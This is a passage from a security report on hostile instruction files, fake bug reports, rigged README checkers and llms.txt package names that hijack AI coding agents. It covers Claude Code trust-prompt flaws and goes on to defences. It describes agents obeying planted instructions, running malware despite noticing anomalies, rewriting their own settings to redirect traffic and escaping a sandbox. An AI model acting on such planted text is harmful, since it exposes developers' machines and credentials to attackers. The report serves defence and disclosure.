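
It is less clear that these two files were attacks, because some users may have installed the settings knowingly to get cheaper access to Claude. Still, Google traced one file to a business that looked suspicious. It had no identifiable legal owner, took payment only in cryptocurrency, and offered support only on Discord and Telegram. Forever Security added a way to make the agent write the redirection into its own settings.

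The best indication of how common hostile instruction files were is a scan by the security firm Mitiga between April and June 2026. It covered more than 50,000 files from over 7,000 public projects, including AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files. *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports one live case in which a file contained instructions for an agent to copy everything the developer typed to an outside server. Mitiga also found settings that redirected Claude Code's requests, and many passwords that developers had accidentally left in their files.

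One confirmed case of this kind suggests that such files were rare in public projects, at least those that Mitiga's scanner could recognise. The collection included some hostile files that Mitiga had made to train the scanner, so it can't give a reliable rate. Mitiga did not assess whether any of the files had harmed anyone, and Google's article gives no number of victims.

### Fake bug reports

An agent can also encounter hostile text in material it fetches while working. In June 2026 the security firm Tenet Security published a large test of this with fake bug reports.

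Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect reports of errors in their software. The address that an app or website sends these reports to is often public, because it is part of software that anyone can download. Anyone who finds the address can send a false report containing a command, without logging in. Later, a developer may ask a coding agent to fix the latest errors, and the agent fetches the reports from Sentry and reads the false one. If the attack succeeds, the agent runs the command with the developer's permissions.

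Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 organisations exposed in this way. Agents at more than 100 companies ran the firm's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. One of these agents belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion (TechSpective, 2026). The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when they had instructions to ignore it.

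Tenet puts its success rate at 85 per cent, which is probably a share of the attempts in which an agent read the report. It can't be a share of the exposed organisations, because 100 out of 2,388 is about 4 per cent. The 2,388 are best understood as an upper limit on how many of the companies Tenet examined an attacker could have reached, since a company can have a public Sentry address without letting an agent read its error reports.

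This was a test using Tenet's own code, but it reached agents that companies had set up for their own work. Forever Security's figures come from the firm's own machines, so Tenet's results make it easier to believe that agents in ordinary use would often follow a planted file. The results are also a little surprising, because models are supposed to give text from outside tools the lowest priority, well below an instruction file.

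Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry added a filter for the content of the reports, but SC Media says a broader fix is difficult as long as agents treat untrusted text as commands.

The fake reports also weaken part of Forever Security's claim that its finding is new. The firm argues that the web can now plant instructions that a user's own agent will carry out, but Tenet had already shown that a stranger could do this over the internet without the user downloading anything. Tenet's method reaches only developers who have connected their agent to Sentry, though, while a web page that saves a file could reach anyone who visits it.

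### A security check that ran the malware

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack it named "Friendly Fire". Its researchers added a harmful program to a copy of geopy, an open-source library that finds the coordinates of addresses. They disguised the program as part of the project's security checker and recommended the checker in the README. Then they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security.

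Both agents ran the harmful program. They read the README, inspected the checker, decided it was safe and used it for the task. A user who asked for this review would have been trying to avoid such software.

Claude Code was in its auto mode and Codex in a similar one, so the attack got past both the agent and the model meant to stop it. Like the README attacks studied by Kao and colleagues, it relied on text that an agent has good reason to read. It did not need the agents' own settings files, which had been the source of several Claude Code flaws that Anthropic has patched.

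The researchers developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match the source code it supposedly came from, but both still ran the program. The institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but doesn't say how many attempts failed.

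The institute opposes the rapid adoption of AI agents for cyber defence and uses its test to argue against it, so readers have reason to want a proper success rate. But others can easily check the test, because the institute published its files with the harmful part removed.

The researchers also succeeded with variations that used CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and a similar instruction file for Codex. This result was less prominent but matters more for the Downloads case, because by July 2026 a published report had already described hostile instruction files making both agents run an attacker's program.

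The institute also mentions a real case from May 2026, apparently a protest. The maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, was tired of people who let AI write their code. He added an instruction telling agents to delete their jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

### Website guides that named missing packages

A case from August 2026 involved text that nobody had written to deceive an agent. Some websites now offer AI systems a guide to their contents in a file called llms.txt. A software company might use the file to list the packages that customers need. If it lists a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name and publish malware under it.

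Researchers at an Israeli start-up looked for such mistakes on 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, they found 8,265 of these files. On 120 of the domains, about one in fifty, one file pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

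The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the errors to outdated documentation, plain mistakes and names that an AI had made up.

This is the earlier case that most resembles the function-color installation. In both, an agent read a package name in a text file and tried to install the package without confirming that it was trustworthy. The companies' files were genuine, so they needed no disguise. They also had no special authority as instruction files, which again suggests that an agent will often follow a routine request to install something wherever it finds it.

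### What was new in October 2026

| Case | What the agent read | Test or real attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's library, July 2025 | AGENTS.md that the library wrote | Test | Codex added a hidden delay |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | CLAUDE.md in a proposed change | Real attack | Claude Code refused twice |
| TrapDoor, May 2026 | Modified CLAUDE.md and Cursor files | Real attack | Number of agents that obeyed not known |
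| Tenet Security's bug reports, June 2026 | False error reports from Sentry | Test on companies' agents | Agents at more than 100 companies ran test code |
| Friendly Fire, July 2026 | README or instruction file | Test | Claude Code and Codex ran a harmful program |
| llms.txt files, August 2026 | Companies' own faulty guides | Test | A test package ran at a Fortune 500 company |
| Downloads file, October 2026 | AGENTS.md in Downloads | Apparently a real attack | Security software blocked the malware |

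Claims that an attack is the first of its kind are common in this field. In 2025 criminals tampered with Nx, a popular programming tool, so that it directed any AI tools on a victim's computer to search for passwords and other valuable data. More than 1,000 computers sent information back. Menn's *How hackers are turning their victims' AI against them* quotes Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, who knew of no earlier attempt to hijack a victim's own AI. Levi made a similar claim about the malicious skills a few months later. Both claims can be true because they describe slightly different attacks.

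Forever Security's claim is also too broad. Hostile instruction files, the idea of redirecting Claude Code's requests, and malware run by an agent on a real customer's machine all had precedents. On 23 April 2026 the security firm Field Effect detected a password-stealing program after a Cursor session running Claude Code had executed it. In that case, though, the attackers had tricked the person using the agent into giving it the harmful request, whereas Forever Security's customer could have asked for something innocent.

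In the earlier attacks through instruction files, the file came with a project, package or skill that somebody had chosen to fetch. None of these cases used the Downloads folder, where a file can arrive without anyone choosing it. Planting a file there could expose many more people, including those who never copy a stranger's code, but Forever Security has shown this route only in its own demonstration.

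The firm exaggerates when it says this "was never possible before". Websites could already save files to Downloads, and the attack became possible once agents began to load instruction files from whatever folder they started in. People had apparently overlooked the combination, or at least not published it.

The case is also new because, if the firm's account is accurate, the firm caught an agent following such a file on a customer's computer. Google and Mitiga had found hostile files but not their victims, and Claude Code had refused the bot's instructions in February.

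## What agent makers, browser makers and users can do

### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever Security does not blame the companies whose agents it misled. "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch," its researchers write, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers built it to do. They compare the agent to a browser that displays a dangerous phishing page while working properly. They therefore expect the attack to remain possible.

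They are right in a narrow sense. A patch normally corrects software that doesn't do what its maker intended, and Codex loads instruction files just as OpenAI's documentation describes. But the phishing comparison also counts against them, because it shows that a company can change a design that turns out to be dangerous even if it has no bug. Chrome, Firefox and Safari now warn people before they open a known phishing page, although the browsers would display the page correctly.

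Anthropic has already done this with Claude Code. When a user first opens a folder, a prompt asks whether they trust its contents. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) tested this prompt for the security firm Check Point and describe the result in *Caught in the Hook*. They made a project whose settings contained a command for Claude Code to run at startup. According to the prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected to be asked again before the command ran. Instead, the command ran as soon as they accepted the prompt, and it opened a calculator.

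Although Claude Code had worked as designed and the user had agreed to trust the folder, Anthropic treated the report as a security matter. It received the report on 21 July 2025, finished a more explicit warning by 26 August and published an advisory three days later.

### Two flaws that took effect before consent

Donenfeld and Vanunu then found two ways for a project to act before the user had answered the trust prompt at all.

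The first involved helper programs like the one the planted file added to Codex's settings. Claude Code normally asked before starting a project's helper programs, but the project's own settings could mark them as already approved. In the test, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September 2025, 19 days after the report, so that no helper program starts before the user consents, regardless of the project's settings. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.0.111 as affected.

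The second flaw exposed the user's API key, which works like a login token and identifies the account that pays for Claude. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. The program sent several requests to the new address before the user could answer the trust prompt, and each one carried the key. Even a user who refused the prompt would already have exposed the key. Anthropic took two months to fix this, until 28 December 2025. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists 2.0.65 as the first safe version.

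Forever Security's researchers used the same kind of redirection in October 2026, ten months after the fix. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, the fix makes Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it sends anything. The fix could not help in Forever's test because the user was already working in the folder and Claude Code itself saved the new address.

*TrustFall* (2026), a report on a related problem by the security firm Adversa AI, describes a stronger fix that stopped projects from setting the address at all. Forever's result fits Donenfeld and Vanunu's account better than *TrustFall*'s, because an address saved in the folder's settings still took effect.

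Another flaw became public in March 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains that a project's settings could make Claude Code skip the trust prompt and start in a mode with fewer checks.

The flaws that bypassed the trust prompt were bugs by Anthropic's own standards, so they don't refute Forever's argument. The July 2025 report is better evidence against it, because the user in that case had consented and Anthropic changed the product anyway.

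### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic later took a stricter view of what counts as its problem and declined a report from Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa AI. Utevsky found that a project could still start its own helper programs, with all the user's permissions, as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt by pressing Enter once. Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary and treats accepting it as consent to the project's whole configuration. On this view, the 2025 flaw was a violation because the programs started before the prompt, while programs that start after the user accepts it are part of the design.

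Adversa AI objects that users can't tell what they are agreeing to, though it doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the line there. The older prompt warned that a project might run code through helper programs, and let the user trust the folder without enabling them. Anthropic apparently added this warning after Check Point's first report. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the user created the project or trusts it, with "yes" preselected.

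Anthropic's argument from consent is weaker for Downloads than for a project copied from the internet. A user can look through a copied project before accepting the prompt, but a file can arrive in Downloads long after the user trusted the folder. The prompt's question also fits Downloads badly, since the folder was not created as a project.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2025 when it declined to change Codex after NVIDIA's report, but its reasoning in that case does not apply to a text file planted in Downloads.

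Neither company had commented on Forever Security's research when *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* appeared on 25 October. Cornelißen reported no statement on 27 October, and the anoni.net overview had found none by 2 November. According to Schneier, both companies also did not answer requests for comment after the August test with unclaimed package names.

Agent makers are best placed to prevent the attack because only the agent's software treats the contents of an AGENTS.md file as instructions. They can add a condition that must be met before it does so. Browsers handle the file like any other text file, and users see Downloads as just their own folder. Browser makers and users can still reduce the risk, but they don't know which files an agent will treat as instructions.

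### Asking before a file is saved

A defence can stop the attack at any step between the website and the attacker's command. The browser prompt that Brave and Safari already show by default acts earliest, and BleepingComputer's check of Brave is the best evidence that it works against this attack.

The download prompt stops a file from arriving without the user's knowledge. It doesn't stop a file inside an archive that the user meant to download, or one that another program puts in the folder. Its protection also depends on how the person or browsing agent answers it. It adds a click to every download.

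A browser could instead ask only about file names that coding agents treat as instructions. Few people download an AGENTS.md on its own, so the question would seldom appear and users would be more likely to notice it. Browser makers would have to update their list of names as agents adopt new ones, and this work would be making up for a decision by other companies.

### Telling the agent where a file came from

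Coding agents could use the record of origin that browsers already attach to many downloads. Before loading an instruction file, the agent would check for this record and, if it found one, ask the user whether to load the file or treat it as ordinary text rather than as instructions. This is a proposal, though Microsoft's restrictions on macros in downloaded Word documents are a close precedent.

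Such a check would not depend on the model's judgement, so making the file look legitimate would not help an attacker. Developers would barely notice the check in ordinary projects, because Git does not label the files it copies.

For the same reason, the check would miss instruction files in projects copied with Git, and files written by a program already on the computer, such as NVIDIA's rigged library. Some tools also drop the label when they unpack an archive. The check might not have helped Forever's customer either, because nobody knows whether the planted file had a label.

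### Not trusting Downloads automatically

An agent could also treat Downloads as an untrusted folder, however often the user has worked there. It could still open and sort the files, but it would ask before loading an instruction file from the folder. This rule would also cover files without a label, because it applies to the whole folder.

The approval prompts would interrupt people who unpack projects in Downloads and work on them there. Agent makers could reduce the interruptions by having the agent ask only when an instruction file is new or has changed since the user last approved it. In a shared project, the agent would still ask whenever a colleague edits the file, so makers might limit the rule to folders that Git doesn't track.

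Claude Code users already have a cruder version of this control. They can stop Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md, according to the announcement that Sarajčić quotes. This would have kept the customer's planted file out of a Claude Code session, but it doesn't affect CLAUDE.md, the file Forever used in its own test. Users would also lose useful guidance in projects that have only an AGENTS.md.

Some risk would remain even if agents refused entirely to load the file as instructions. An agent asked to sort Downloads might still open AGENTS.md as one of the files to sort. The text would then have the same standing as a web page or a README. That is an improvement, but agents in the README study also often followed planted instructions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that instructions in ordinary documentation trigger no trust prompt in Claude Code.

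### Showing what the agent has loaded

The line in which Claude Code names the AGENTS.md it has loaded is easy to display, but the model already has the instructions by the time the user sees it. Google's Gemini CLI handles helper programs better. When Adversa AI compared four coding agents, only Gemini CLI listed each of a project's helper programs by name in the trust prompt, before any of them started. Cursor's agent gave a general warning about such programs, and Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot didn't mention them. An agent could also list instruction files by name in the trust prompt, before loading them, with the date each one arrived.

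A file's name helps only a user who knows that the file should not be there. Users who open the file may still miss a harmful instruction, as reviewers of altered READMEs did in a study by Kao and colleagues. A separate model could read the file first and point out unusual requests, though the models in that study varied widely in how much they caught.

On-screen warnings don't protect a session that nobody is watching. Adversa found that Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs unattended, for example to check proposed changes to a project automatically. The same attack then needs no key press.

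### Requiring consent for settings changes

Both of Forever's attacks depended on the agent changing its own settings. If only a person could change those settings, the planted file could not have made the attacker's program start with every later Codex session, and the test file could not have redirected Claude Code.

Claude Code already asks the user in many cases, but about half of the changes in Forever's tests still went through. Users who see the question have to judge a technical request that looks like their employer's policy, and the preselected answer matters when they are in a hurry. All four agents in Adversa's comparison preselected "yes" for trusting the folder.

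Adversa proposes that a project should not be able to approve its own helper programs, that the user should have to approve each new one by name, and that the preselected answer should be "no". Claude Code already shows a red warning, with refusal preselected, if a project tries to switch off approval prompts. Adversa considers helper programs more dangerous than that setting because they start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that extra protection for one does not mean the other lacks a boundary.

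These proposals would not stop the attack on Codex, because the planted file led Codex itself to change the user's personal settings. The proposals would move risky settings there from the project, so that a stranger's project can't change them directly. They also need a rule about who may write the personal settings, or an agent that accepts an attacker's instructions can still change them.

Companies can already get much of this protection through managed settings, which an administrator controls. In Claude Code, these override all other settings, including project and user settings. When a company installs them with device-management software, the operating system prevents the user from changing them, which should also stop an agent running with the user's permissions from doing so. An administrator should therefore be able to prevent the redirection in Forever's test by setting the server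 address in the managed settings.

Individual developers can install managed settings too, though Adversa expects few to do so, because most people accept a coding agent's defaults. In a company, someone has to learn what each setting does, keep the list current and make exceptions for teams with unusual needs.

NVIDIA recommends a broader version of the same idea, advising companies to limit which files agents can read and write, protect instruction files with security software, and set up alerts for unexpected changes. It gives no measurements of how well these steps work. Alerts on instruction files may raise many false alarms in software projects, where developers routinely edit these files, but a new instruction file in Downloads is rare enough to be worth checking.

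### Keeping the agent in a sandbox

Sandboxes are the most developed existing safeguard, but the evidence on them is mixed. OpenDevin's sandbox prevented a leak in the README study, while Codex got around its own in Forever's test. If an agent can leave its sandbox, the protection depends on how strict the approval for leaving is.

A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm inside the area where the agent is allowed to work. Codex needed no internet access to add the hidden delay in NVIDIA's demonstration. Some software around the agent may also run outside the sandbox. Adversa found that a project's helper programs for Claude Code ran as ordinary programs that could read the user's files anywhere on the disk.

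The sandbox could not have protected the login token in Forever's second experiment either, because Claude Code has to send the token with its requests to an outside server. A network rule would have to allow Anthropic's address and block every other one, and companies with a genuine gateway would have to add its address.

For stricter isolation, users can run the whole agent in a virtual machine that holds only one project. Malware there could reach the project and any credentials the user had copied in, but not the user's family photos or saved browser passwords. Setting up the machine and moving files in and out is reasonable for a long software project but hard to justify for a two-minute job. A virtual machine is particularly unsuitable for tidying Downloads, because the agent needs access to the folder that may contain the planted file.

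### Blocking harmful packages

Package blocking has the best record in this case because it protected Forever's customer. It works even when the browser, the user and the model have all missed the danger. Blocking a known malicious package also rarely interferes with real work.

It can stop only what somebody has already identified. In the August test with unclaimed names, the packages were new and nobody had reported them. Schneier writes that the researchers received the first response within an hour, then responses from a few dozen more machines at large companies and start-ups. Records of which program had started each installation pointed to agents including Claude Code, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The test packages were harmless, but a criminal could have spread malicious ones in the hours before anyone raised an alarm.

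Some companies refuse packages that are only a few days old, which gives researchers time to examine them. That rule would catch many new attacks but probably not function-color, because the package it depends on had been on npm since July 2024. A list of approved packages would have stopped function-color, but developers would face a delay whenever they needed something new. NVIDIA also advises projects to specify the exact version of each package they use. This protects against a bad update to a package already in the project, but not against an agent that adds a new package.

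Package controls would not have affected Forever's attack on Claude Code, because the attack installed nothing. Scanners that look for harmful files may also be slow to recognise harmful text and settings. Security products at first missed the malicious editor settings that Google Cloud describes, but VirusTotal's Code Insight tool flagged them because it assessed what they would make the editor do.

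The remaining option is to monitor the agent's behaviour, which is what Forever sells. Tenet Security warns that firewalls and security software on the computer may struggle to catch a hijacked agent. An agent normally starts other programs all day, so an alarm for each one would soon be useless. Adversa suggests a narrower alarm, for a long-running program that matches an entry in the settings of a project the user recently copied from someone else.

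### Where to start an agent, and what to look for

Cornelißen recommends that users never start an agent in Downloads or their home folder, and always start it in the top folder of a project they know. For a quick job, such as converting one spreadsheet, he suggests making an empty folder. The user can then copy the spreadsheet into it and start the agent there.

Claude Code searches more widely for instruction files, which is a good reason to avoid the home folder and to create the empty folder outside Downloads.

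This advice is easy to follow for most tasks, but it doesn't help somebody who wants an agent to tidy Downloads, because the agent has to work in that folder. They can reduce the risk by checking the folder themselves for files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md before starting the agent. They don't need to judge what such a file says. An instruction file has no ordinary purpose in Downloads, so finding one they did not put there is reason enough to stop.

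Elsewhere on the disk, instruction files are normal, so users have to read them. The VPNLab.io article advises people to read any file written by someone else before an agent uses it, and David suggests treating these files like code they are about to run. Users should read the whole file, because an attacker may put the harmful request at the end. Requests to install something, change the agent's settings or switch off a protection deserve the most attention.

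The settings need a separate check, because they may have changed in an earlier session. In Codex, the signs of tampering are unfamiliar helper programs and a changed server address. In Claude Code, the main sign is an unexpected server address in the folder's or the user's personal settings. An employee who finds an unfamiliar gateway address can ask the IT department whether it is genuine.

Cornelißen and the VPNLab.io article advise users to leave approval prompts and the sandbox on. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that users should keep Claude Code up to date and check a project's settings before opening it. Updating protects against the flaws that Anthropic has fixed, but not against an instruction file in a folder the user has already trusted.

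### Cleaning up after an attack

Deleting the planted file does not undo the changed settings, so the VPNLab.io article advises users to remove those settings by hand and then replace their tokens.

Claude Code users need to remove the false address from the settings before getting a new token, because otherwise the next request from that folder will send the new token to the attacker too. It is also safer to make the repairs without the affected agent, because a session in that folder may be taking its commands from the attacker's server.

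A changed setting does not prove that malware ran. Adversa AI warns that clean logs do not rule it out either, because a helper program can start before the agent displays anything and may leave no trace in them. If someone has run the agent on an untrusted project, Adversa AI recommends replacing every credential that the computer could reach, including keys for npm, code-sharing sites and cloud services. This can take a developer most of a day, and automated systems that use the old keys may stop working until someone updates them.

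A stolen key can also affect colleagues. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an API key let them access files that other members of the same Anthropic workspace had uploaded, and that a thief could delete files there. They tested API keys, but Forever captured a login token, which may give different access. An employee who finds a redirected address should tell their company promptly so that it can cancel the credential and check what the attacker did with it.

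npm's removal of function-color does not delete a copy already on the disk. Forever advises treating a computer that has the package installed as compromised, according to the VPNLab.io article. The owner should then change passwords from a different device, because malware on the first one could record the new passwords as they type them.
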